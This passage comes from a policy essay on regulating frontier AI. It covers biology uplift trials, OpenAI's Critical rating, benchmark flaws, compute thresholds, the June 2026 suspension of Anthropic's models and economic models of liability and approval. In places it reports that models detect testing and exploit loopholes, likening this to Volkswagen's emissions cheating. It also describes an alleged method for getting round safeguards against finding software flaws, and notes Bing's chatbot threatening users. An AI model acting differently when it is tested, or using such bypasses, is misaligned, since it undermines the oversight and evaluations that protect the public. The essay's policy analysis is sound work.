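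But only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and no similar trial of those seems to have followed.

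Several companies had meanwhile added safeguards to their 2025 models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards may have been unnecessary, or the trial may have been too small to show that they were needed. A regulator would have had to decide without knowing which was true.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of concern. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. Under the 2025 version, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

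OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer rating a model at its highest level of danger and restricting it before release. OpenAI's plan calls for halting development at the Critical level until safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI alone decided that they were. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it also had more evidence than test results alone.

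### Where the tests fall short

A test can't reliably measure a model's abilities if its tasks are too easy for the model. The nonprofit METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, based on how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, those tasks couldn't have reliably shown whether a model was over it.

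Tests also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was once the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which made models look less capable than they were. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which inflated their scores. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, and the research group Epoch AI later rated it "Flawed". Epoch also corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Neither benchmark measures danger, but researchers had studied both closely, and a regulator should expect at least as many faults in newer tests that fewer people have checked.

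The most troubling weakness is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this and the exploiting of loopholes in tests have become more common, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to do the same in training without its developer intending it.

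Success on a test of dangerous abilities is much better evidence of what a model can do than failure is. If a model takes over a simulated network, it can do at least that. If it doesn't, it may have lacked the right tools, needed more attempts or held back. So a law can reasonably use success to trigger extra duties, but it shouldn't treat failure as proof of safety. A safe harbour for models that fail such tests would rely on the weaker evidence.

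### Computing power as a substitute

Most of the laws avoid having to judge danger directly by counting the computing operations used in training, as the EU AI Act does and SB 1047 would have done. A company can estimate this number before training begins, and the number is harder to dispute than a judgment about danger.

The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to its ability. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Bengio and colleagues add that more of the improvement now comes after initial training, including from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Two copies of one model can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve, even with the same training compute. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that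 smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the best defence of these thresholds in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the damage from a bad threshold depends on the rule attached to it. A reporting duty that catches a harmless model by mistake gives the company some extra paperwork, whereas a ban on releasing the same model deprives the public of something useful. Until governments can evaluate models well, they think computing power or cost may be the only workable way to decide who must report. This is convincing for large models, but a reporting duty based on computing power or cost would miss a small dangerous one.

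### The June 2026 suspension

The United States government has once stopped a frontier model because of a predicted danger. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. It had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the most significant American step yet to restrict such models.

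The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. American law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

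The government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Nearly everything else known about the evidence comes from Anthropic. As Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the company said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described only one method, verbally. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that defenders used them for this every day.

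Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That objection is strong if any successful trick is enough to justify an order, but weaker if Fable 5 could do much more damage than its rivals once tricked. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true, because the government didn't publish its evidence at the time.

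The suspension disrupted businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. They had to search their systems for anything that might still send requests to it, which would have been hard for some because programs can switch to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage.

On 26 June, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, published by CNA). He didn't say whether Anthropic had fixed a serious weakness or the government had decided that the weakness was minor.

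The episode gives some support to an emergency power. The government acted within days of the release, far faster than any legislature could, and reversed itself in under three weeks. Acting quickly gave the country time to deal with the danger if it was real, and the reversal meant that any mistake was temporary.

The episode is poor support for an emergency power this loose. An order based on nationality doesn't match the danger, since an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one. Because the government gave no detailed written reasons, outsiders can't learn from the case what evidence should be enough next time. Bullock's worry that a president could abuse emergency powers applies here too. Such a power would be safer if officials had to write down their evidence and renew the order by a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for final orders. The episode also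 affected other companies, including OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

### Testing, approval and liability in one model

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised January 2024) uses an economic model to study how a government should regulate an AI product when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. In the model, a developer chooses how novel to make the product. A more novel product is more useful, but its harm is harder to predict. The developer can sell it to everyone at once or first try it on a small group to learn how harmful it is.

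Let u be the benefit of the product, φ² the harm it does to each person, and N the number of people other than the developer. Society is better off without the product when

φ² > u/(N + 1)

The developer considers only the harm to itself, so it withdraws it only when φ² > u. In a society with 99 other people, the developer would tolerate a hundred times as much harm as society should.

| Policy | Tests when it should? | Withdraws harmful products? | Chooses the right novelty? |
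|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing alone | Yes | No | No |
| Testing plus official approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liability up to the developer's revenue | No | Yes | No |
| Required testing plus that capped liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table applies only if the product is uncertain enough to be worth testing. Otherwise, required testing only delays a product that people could already be using.

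Testing alone fails because the developer learns about the harm but has little reason to care. Requiring approval stops the worst products, but the developer still builds something too novel because most of the harm below the official limit falls on other people. Capped liability fails earlier, while the harm is still unknown. The developer's losses in the worst cases stop at its revenue, so it expects to pay too little and may release the product too early.

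Required testing makes capped liability effective because the developer learns of the harm before it sells widely. If the damages would take all its revenue, the developer has nothing to gain by selling, so higher damages wouldn't change its decision. Guerreiro and colleagues saw it as an advantage that officials would not have to approve each release under this system.

This result is less helpful for catastrophes than it looks, because it assumes that a small trial reveals the harm exactly. Even if a test revealed the hypothetical developer's 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the developer couldn't pay for most of the damage, so it might well go ahead. Testing and capped liability work together for harms that show up during a trial, such as fraud, but a rare disaster probably won't show up in one.

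In a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed both the model and the advice. In the new model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and nobody can observe how optimistic they are. Liability then fails even without a cap, because a developer who expects no harm also expects to pay no damages. A tax in advance could correct for this if officials knew what each developer believed. But developers would pay less tax if they seemed more worried, so they would have a reason to exaggerate their concern.

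The new advice is for the regulator to limit the first trial and then approve the product or order its withdrawal. When the product is too uncertain to release at once, the right number of people in the trial is

μ = κ·(α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number that would reveal the danger for certain. N is now the whole population. The exponent α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning something rises with the size of the trial. Λ is the value of what the trial could teach, divided by the net cost of exposing people to the product. A more dangerous product should therefore have a smaller trial. This policy works when liability is capped, and officials don't need to know what developers believe.

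Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited trial. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a Mythos model so that it could learn about the risks first. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' theoretical model, a developer left to itself makes such trials too large, or skips them when society would want one.

The approval scheme comes out best partly because the model measures society's welfare using the regulator's beliefs, an assumption that people dispute for frontier AI. A regulator who is too fearful would use the power to withhold approval to block good products. The 2026 model also starts with a finished product, so the developer can't respond to approval by building something too novel. The two versions therefore don't contradict each other, and a government might want approval to control releases and liability to influence design.

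Neither version helps much when a release can't be undone. A trial then has no value, and the regulator has to compare expected benefit with expected harm before the release. An official deciding whether a company may publish its model weights is in this position, and the quality of advance testing matters most in such cases.

### Rules that produce evidence

Some people would require a high standard of proof for any strong rule. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) supported such a standard for "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

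Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, because companies decide what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. A clean safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before its crew died on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what a developer may do from rules about how it must work. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to move quickly on duties to document risks, report incidents or register models, because those duties produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for rules of this second kind. As of February 2025, the EU had adopted nearly all of them at least in part, while the United States had little more than a government AI institute. None of the places they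 studied let courts compare one developer's safety documents with another's, as SB 1047 would have.

They answer the complaint that this would burden companies by saying that the largest developers already do much of it. That is a fair answer for registration and incident reports, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled people and deep access to the company. They also accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but say this would happen because the evidence persuaded people.

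Casado's question is still a good one, because without a comparison group that had only the internet, researchers in the biology trial might have credited AI with every success. But the trial took months and left wide uncertainty about models that were soon out of date. A government that demanded such proof for each new model would always lag behind AI development.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's expert group published in June 2025, reached nearly the same conclusion as Casper and colleagues. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had helped write the paper that Casper and colleagues criticised. They had also complained that it didn't disclose some authors' ties to companies, including Li's role as a co-founder of the AI company World Labs. The California group recommended disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It counted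 simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harm, and noted that people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

A sceptic can answer that physics predicts what a bomb will do, while no comparable theory predicts what a model will do. The analyst who said SB 53 punished missing paperwork was also criticising this approach, since the law grew out of the group's advice. People who want stronger rules have the opposite complaint, that a company can disclose a danger and still release the model. Both complaints are fair, but neither justifies going without the information. In August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of where AI researchers agree, also asked governments to set up reporting by frontier developers because the reports would help research.

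### What a law can require now

The duties that officials can write today are the ones that need the least knowledge of how dangerous a model is.

| Duty | What officials need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test for named dangers and publish the methods and results | Which dangers to name | The company may test badly |
| Let outsiders examine the model | Who is competent and independent | Few people are both |
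| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Very little | The plan may promise little |
| Report incidents and near misses | What counts as one | The company may not notice, or may keep quiet |
| Keep the risk of catastrophe below a set level | How likely a catastrophe is, and how much risk to accept | Nobody can measure it reliably |

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. American aviation officials expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how likely such a failure is from the failure rates of parts they have tested for decades. Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' safety plans typically set no explicit numerical limit, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

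A limit on how often an AI model may cause a serious incident would be hard to enforce through testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a model causes a serious incident in fewer than one in a million tasks, the tester would need about three million runs without an incident. The runs would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. Even then, a skilled attacker might find a method that no tester tried.

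A legislature would also have to choose how much risk to accept, which partly depends on values. Companies already choose differently. In early 2026, Meta's plan ruled out releasing a model it rated High, while OpenAI's allowed release of a High model with enough safeguards. A law could require both companies to publish the probability of disaster on which they base a rating. The estimates would be rough, but outsiders could compare them and ask the companies to defend them.
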